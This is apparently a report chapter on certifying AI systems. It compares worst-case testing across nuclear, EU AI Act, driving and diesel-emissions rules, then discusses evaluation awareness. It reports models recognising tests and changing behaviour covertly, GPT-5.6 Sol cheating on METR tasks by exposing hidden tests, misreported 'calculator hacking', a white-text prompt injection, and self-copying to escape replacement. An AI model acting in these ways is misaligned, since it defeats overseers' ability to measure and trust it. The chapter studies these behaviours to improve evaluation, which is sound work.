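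A credible worst case depends much more on judgement for floods than for the pipe or the temperature. The original design of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and its operator raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002. The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 14 metres, knocked out the emergency power and led to three meltdowns. Two rounds of expert judgement had set the limit too low. Such an error would be worse against attackers, because they can deliberately aim for conditions beyond the limit.

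After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a rule for natural disasters beyond the design basis. Owners must have strategies and equipment to keep the fuel cool when a plant has lost all its alternating-current power and, for most designs, its normal access to cooling water. Because the rule specifies the loss, owners don't have to predict which disaster will cause it. A certifier could similarly ask the pharmacy how soon anyone would notice if someone got past the filter by a method nobody had thought of, and who could switch the assistant off.

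### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets the developer, which it calls the provider, set most of the limits. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use. The instructions, advertising and technical documentation all count as evidence of this purpose. Article 3 also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

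Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of both the intended purpose and such misuse. The developer must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose. Under Article 15, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

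The Act treats software that ranks applications for warehouse jobs as high-risk. Its developer can narrow the test by describing a narrow purpose, much as a developer can improve a worst-case result by shrinking the set of inputs. The definitions limit this tactic in two ways. If the developer promises help with "every vacancy" in a brochure, testing on warehouse jobs alone is not enough. Even if the brochure mentions only warehouse jobs, a recruiter will probably try the software on office jobs too, so the developer should foresee that misuse.

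Two evaluators would probably agree on these points, and also that busy recruiters will accept the ranking without reading the applications. They might well disagree about an applicant who hides a line of white text telling the software to rank her first. One evaluator could treat this as foreseeable behaviour under Article 9 and the other as an attack under Article 15. Which article applies matters less than the strength of the test, which neither article specifies. If one evaluator tries ten phrases from the internet and the other trains a model to write better ones, they could report very different attack success rates for the same software, and both could claim to have followed the Act.

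This vagueness is partly justified, because Article 15 covers both cancer detectors and recruitment tools, and an attacker who is credible for one may be implausible for the other. But the take-off rule also covers aircraft of very different sizes, and it still specifies a failure and a minimum rate of climb for each number of engines. Authorities could do something similar for AI by publishing a reference attacker for each area of use.

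The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 9 and 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it was signed on 8 July. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products. Developers can still use tests they have already prepared, but Articles 9 and 15 do not require anyone to run them until the new dates.

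Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 and covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The article does not describe the adversary, but developers can consult a separate document that does.

### Likely misusers and expected use

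The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. It applies to models, not to finished products such as the pharmacy's assistant, although developers should consider the software that others may build a model into.

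Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum levels for elicitation. Developers' testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model equivalent tools and scaffolding. The expected context includes products that the developer is planning or considering, as well as products that others have built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use.

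Either the likely misuser or ordinary use can set the more demanding minimum. When a model's weights are published, the likely misuser sets it, because a skilled group can retrain the model to stop refusing. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, two features that OpenAI offers to every developer nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A tester who left them off would have fallen short of the expected use context even if no attacker existed.

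The test condition in the *Code of Practice* is a credible worst case. The Code defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of what a model can "likely" attain, rather than everything conceivable. This still requires more than common practice, because the techniques must be at least state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice. Testers must also minimise the risk that a model deceives them by underperforming.

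Whether two evaluators derive the same test depends on the scenario, which the developer writes. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk but leaves their number and level of detail to the developer. In a biological weapons scenario, an evaluator can match a lone amateur with a chat account by prompting carefully, but must retrain the model to match a group with experts and a few million dollars, like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. Two evaluators who receive the same scenario should at least agree on the type of attacker, though their own skill may differ. The chapter limits that difference a little by suggesting qualifications for testers, such as a doctorate or three years' relevant work, and by considering at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

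The rules on theft are more precise. Developers must state which attackers their security measures should stop, and these must include "non-state external threats". The glossary defines such threats as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. They start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

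Two laboratories could use this description to hire comparable teams. The teams might still get different results, as any two searches can, but a reader would know what each was trying to simulate. The definition covers only non-state attackers, so a developer has to add intelligence services separately if its models are valuable enough for a government to target.

These numbers apply to people trying to steal a model, not to people trying to misuse it through its normal interface. For safeguards, the chapter requires only that they be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the developer releases the model. A certifier could test safeguards against the attacker defined in the security rules, but that standard would be severe, because an attacker with EUR 1 million could pay for dozens of searches like the one in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak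 on Claude or GPT.

The chapter addresses events beyond the limit in two main ways. First, developers must add a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. The chapter doesn't set the size of this margin, so it could vary widely between developers. Second, developers must report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. This reporting requirement would suit certificates too. A buyer could then see, for example, that the pharmacy's certificate stops applying if customers can upload files, and would know when to ask for a new test.

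### The competent and careful driver

Rules for automated driving set the limit by comparison with a human driver. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. According to the text in Lexploria, a legal database, such a system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Evaluators therefore need to know which collisions a good driver could have prevented. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two mathematical driver models that the regulation provides for this purpose. They apply when another car cuts in, moves out of the lane to reveal a slower vehicle, or brakes ahead.

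*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes two models of how a human driver responds when a slower car cuts in. One uses fixed numbers. The simulated driver notices the other car once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared. The other model uses fuzzy logic, in which a threat can be partly present, so the driver can brake gently at first and harder as the risk increases.

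Because the model's values are fixed, they set an exact gap at which a crash counts as avoidable. Suppose the other car is 10 metres per second (36 km/h) slower. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes, and by another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match. The model therefore avoids a crash if the gap is at least 21 metres when it first detects the other car. An automated car that crashes has failed if the gap was 22 metres, but not if it was 20. If the model reacted half a second faster, the threshold would be 16 metres. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives neither sources nor reasons for its values, although a Japanese industry document provides some background.

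Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, they removed the driver's own braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let the model control the braking. The fixed model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases. The fuzzy model braked much earlier than the drivers had, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements. They conclude that the fixed model does not behave like a competent and careful driver and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful.

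The sample is small, and it favours the human drivers because the researchers selected only events that ended without a crash. That selection probably doesn't explain the difference, since only three of the 685 events in their initial database search were crashes. The result matters for approval because an automated car could have crashed in three situations where ordinary volunteers avoided a collision and still have met the fixed model's standard. Two evaluators who used the same model would get the same answer, but it could be wrong. If they used different models, they could disagree about which crashes were preventable.

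In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted much broader rules, for systems that handle the whole driving task. The rules exist in two parallel versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, approved it on 24 June with three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The other is UN Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, because a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

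The new rules set a similar human standard but do not require a model of the driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, quotes the draft as requiring, as a general concept, safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that manufacturers must present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and that the draft does not prescribe a single measure of performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, a Japanese official who helped lead the work said that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks.

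Two evaluators could easily derive different tests from this standard, and its drafters seem to accept that. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the concept. The manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, assess a list of behaviours, or combine the two, with no presumption that one approach is better. Governments may adopt a version of the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

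This freedom allows for very different technologies and lets an evaluator challenge a manufacturer's whole argument, including parts that no standard test would cover, but two approved cars may have met different standards. The rules require manufacturers to record data and report on performance once the vehicles are on the road, to address events that the safety case did not cover.

British law also requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers, so Britain has to decide what the phrase means. The Department for Transport asked for views in 2025 but found that no clear definition emerged. It says the standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. For example, if 90 out of 100 drivers had one crash per million miles and the other ten had eleven, the average would be two, and a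 car that matched it would crash twice as often as nine out of ten drivers.

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as matching the safest y% of human drivers, which would be a quantile. The department did not include one in its draft. It expects British trials to be too small to show with statistical confidence whether a car meets such a target, at least in the short to medium term, and crash statistics arrive only after the decision to allow the car. Records of past collisions are also unreliable in some areas. These are sound reasons not to make a crash rate the only test before approval, but weaker reasons for having no number at all, because regulators could still use a published target to decide when to withdraw approval.

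The department proposes ten principles about behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. Under one of them, no group of road users should face a disproportionate increase in risk, which limits how far gains for some people can offset losses for others. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete benchmark for lane-keeping systems, in which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two examiners who marked the same drive against this benchmark would probably reach similar verdicts, since they judge drivers professionally. But a drive with an examiner is a small sample of ordinary traffic, and it will rarely include a slow car cutting in 21 metres ahead.

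## Systems that behave differently when tested

Typical-case and worst-case testing both assume that an AI system behaves the same way under test as it does in use. If it doesn't, a larger sample or a longer search only measures its test behaviour more precisely. Car makers have sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted far less during them than on the road.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

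Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. Laboratories ran the test on rollers and followed a published sequence of speeds, so the software could identify it from signs such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software ran the emission controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted 15 to 35 times that limit on the road.

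Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software deliberately, but some diesel cars without such software also emitted far more than the limit in ordinary driving, because their makers had tuned them for the narrow conditions of the test.

The European Union added an on-road test, which has applied to new models since September 2017. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. Each part of the rules addresses a different problem:

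- Real traffic replaces the published sequence of speeds, so software has no fixed pattern to match.
- The test covers temperatures from −7 to 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres. The old laboratory test took place at 20 to 30 °C, which hid cars whose emission controls worked poorly in the cold.
- Cars may exceed the laboratory limit by a fixed factor, which allows for errors in the portable equipment. It began at 2.1, partly to give makers time to adapt, so a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of 80. For new models since September 2023 it is 1.1, or 88 milligrams.
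- Since 2019, authorities have also had to test cars already in use, which guards against makers who submit a specially prepared car.

The range of temperatures and altitudes makes this test a credible worst case. As is usual for such tests, it provides no evidence about how a car behaves outside that range, such as at −15 °C.

### How often AI models recognise tests

An AI model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Researchers measure evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, in two main ways. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which gives a low estimate because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. This gives a high estimate because a model may never consider the question unprompted.

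In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported how a model behaved on alignment tests during one experimental training run. These tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The share of samples in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in the run. OpenAI explains in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that the run was part of o3's training and came before any safety training. It aimed only to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the rate of such remarks stayed at zero.

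Awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. In his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reported that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed this awareness, and fewer when researchers added it.

A fall in such remarks is hard to interpret. In one test that pressures a model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of the capabilities run and o3's release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. The second is a real possibility. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 forum post, researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its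 behaviour without any trace in its reasoning.

Newer models are also better at telling tests from use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They scored each model on how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The choice of real transcripts affects these scores, because all the models in a related experiment judged conversations written by Claude to be more natural than those written by other models.

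If a system behaves differently when tested, its certificate could greatly understate its failure rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Suppose an assistant that recognises tests equally well gives a dangerous answer to 10% of the requests it takes to be real and to none of those it takes to be tests. The laboratory would measure a failure rate of at most 0.11%, while the rate in real use would be about 9.5%. This example is extreme, because a model that can recognise a test when asked will not always consider whether it is being tested or change its behaviour as a result.

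As with diesel cars, an AI system's test results can mislead even when the system has not recognised the test. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will copy itself to escape. An agent at a real company would have to work out that it was being replaced from an email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and it could act on this with real tools. They argue that the model's answer is unlikely to represent what the agent would do, but acknowledge that this is an open empirical question.

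### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

A model can also spoil a test by exploiting it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. It hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to score its work, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

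| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest figure would put it far ahead of both. If a certifier required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, whether Sol needed them would depend only on the scoring rule.

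None of the three rules for scoring attempts in which the model cheats is satisfactory for a maximum-capability test. Counting such an attempt as a success overstates the model's ability, because stealing an answer does not show that the model can do the task. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might also have succeeded honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and long-term trends to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond existing models. A certifier in this position should close the loopholes and run the tasks again, or report all three figures.

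METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR would be more worried about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR warned against treating its evaluation as robust oversight, since OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication.

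### Are extreme scenarios easier to recognise?

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, seems likely to be a bigger problem in worst-case tests, because extreme situations are rare in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested this by separating the task from its environment, such as the simulated users, files and tool outputs. They imitated the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had models do ordinary tasks taken from AISI's use of it. When the models were asked which of two transcripts was the simulation, the best was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

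The models did better when the task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, even though the environment was the same. Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable. Developers probably do not yet give models many tasks with such high stakes, so a well-informed model has good reason to be suspicious. The researchers found no sabotage in the four models they tested, but they note that a model might attempt it only when confident of not being caught.

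*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between alarm and realism. In its tests, an AI auditor invents a scenario and plays the users and tools, and the model under test responds. That model later compares the transcript with a real one. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated transcript as more realistic about half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%.

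The researchers used extra computation in two ways. They let the auditor explore many versions of a conversation, which produced the most alarming behaviour. They also had the model under test criticise each of the auditor's moves so that the auditor could revise it, which produced more realistic tests. The revised transcripts won 26% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5, and on average were far more realistic than the most alarming versions. A laboratory that searches for the worst behaviour may therefore end up with the tests that are easiest to recognise.

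More realism can make a model look better or worse. Sonnet 4.6 went along with more harm when the auditor placed it inside routine work, whereas GPT-5.5 took fewer unrequested drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a study of Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic settings and less encouragement to misbehave reduced sabotage to nearly zero. Li and colleagues mention that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has noticed that its actions there have no consequences, which could explain these decreases. Certifiers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate.

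Models can also recognise tests with ordinary content. GPT-5.2 recognised standard maths and programming tests about as reliably as tests designed to provoke misconduct. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 still identified the simulation more than 80% of the time.

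GPT-5.2 reasoned in writing about grading or oversight more often during the extreme tests. It did so in 62% to 76% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests, but in as few as 0.84% from one group of capability tests and 0.12% of real conversations. This supports the view that awareness of being tested is more likely to affect the results of extreme tests, even if a model can recognise both extreme and typical tests when asked.

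Laboratories with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its awareness of being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python code in a different style when it detected signs that it was being tested. By altering the model's internal activity, they could then make it act as if it were deployed. They had created the test-dependent behaviour themselves, so a certifier would need further evidence before relying on the method for a model whose awareness arose on its own.

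### Tests built from real conversations

In late 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed avoiding artificial scenarios. Li and colleagues describe the method, which takes a real conversation, removes the assistant's last response and has a new model write another. OpenAI has since tested it on a large scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the resulting transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

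Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across all the models they studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the live system.

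The method's advantage also depends on the baseline. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, and it was closer to the actual rate in only 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where forecasts are most useful, beating that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation is still unlikely to reveal rare dangers. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it recommends adversarial tests alongside the simulation. The main sample also excluded business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, so it would not have covered a pharmacy assistant built on an OpenAI model.

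Agents are harder to replay because they change things outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. Giving that model past tool results, the original code and other aids raised the rate at which a judge mistook the simulation for the real session from 11.6% to 49.5%. When the bank Nubank screens its customer service agents, it also replaces tools that could alter customers' records. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) acknowledges that this leaves real side effects untested, and the bank still evaluates the agents in live use.

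Outside certifiers usually lack access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most typical of agents as for other kinds. The pharmacy could give its certifier better data by sharing a recent log of its own customers' conversations with the personal details removed.

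A laboratory can also combine the two approaches. LURE, a method that Ahlqvist and colleagues describe, replays a real session and adds a test request at the end. The pharmacy's laboratory could take a real conversation about painkillers and add a request for a lethal dose. Most of the transcript would then be real, although the last message could still reveal the test. The laboratory would also need to estimate how often real conversations lead to such a request before it could report a failure rate for ordinary use.

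### Retests, monitoring and expiry

Even a perfectly realistic test is evidence only about the period when it is run. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test ending at certification can rule out a later change in behaviour. Certifiers therefore have to keep checking, or limit how long anyone can rely on the original result.

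An unannounced retest stops a developer from tightening the filters for the week of the test. By itself, it does little about a model that recognises tests, because the model can still recognise one from the messages it receives. The testers should therefore use ordinary customer accounts and write as customers do. If 3,000 such requests produce no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate at the time of the retest.

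Monitoring in use avoids the problem of realism, since the conversations are real. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find unexpected misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. Monitoring is especially effective for heavily used systems. If the earlier assistant fails 100 times a day, a monitor that catches half the failures will find about 50 on the first day. A pharmacy with the same failure rate, one in a million, but only 1,000 conversations a day would wait almost three years on average for a single failure, so it would need to share results with other users of the same model.

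Monitoring finds failures after they happen, which is too late for the worst harms. OpenAI also warns that a model might behave well only where it believes someone is watching, and might conclude that conversations with sensitive data leave fewer records. About 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses OpenAI sampled contained some reasoning about grading or oversight. At that rate, a popular assistant would produce thousands of such responses a day.

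An expiry date limits how long buyers can be misled by an outdated certificate. If a certificate lasts a year and nobody checks the system during that time, a change the day after the test can go unnoticed for the whole year. A certifier who can withdraw the certificate early needs a rule for doing so, preferably one both sides agreed on in advance.

Suppose the laboratory examines a random 10,000 of system A's real conversations each month. A's certificate limits its failure rate to 0.2%. As in the original test, 12 or fewer failures support this limit with 95% confidence. If there are 29 or more, the laboratory can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is above the limit, and withdraw the certificate. If there are between 13 and 28, it needs a larger sample. If A's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the next sample should contain about 100 failures, so the laboratory will almost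 certainly notice. But repeated checks produce false alarms. A system exactly at the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of losing its certificate within a year, so the laboratory might raise the 29-failure threshold or confirm the result with a second sample.

Making certificates expire also gives authorities leverage. American emissions certificates cover a single model year, and Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat emissions tests in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel cars. The threat worked because the company needed the next certificate, but a developer that has already published a model's weights may not need another.
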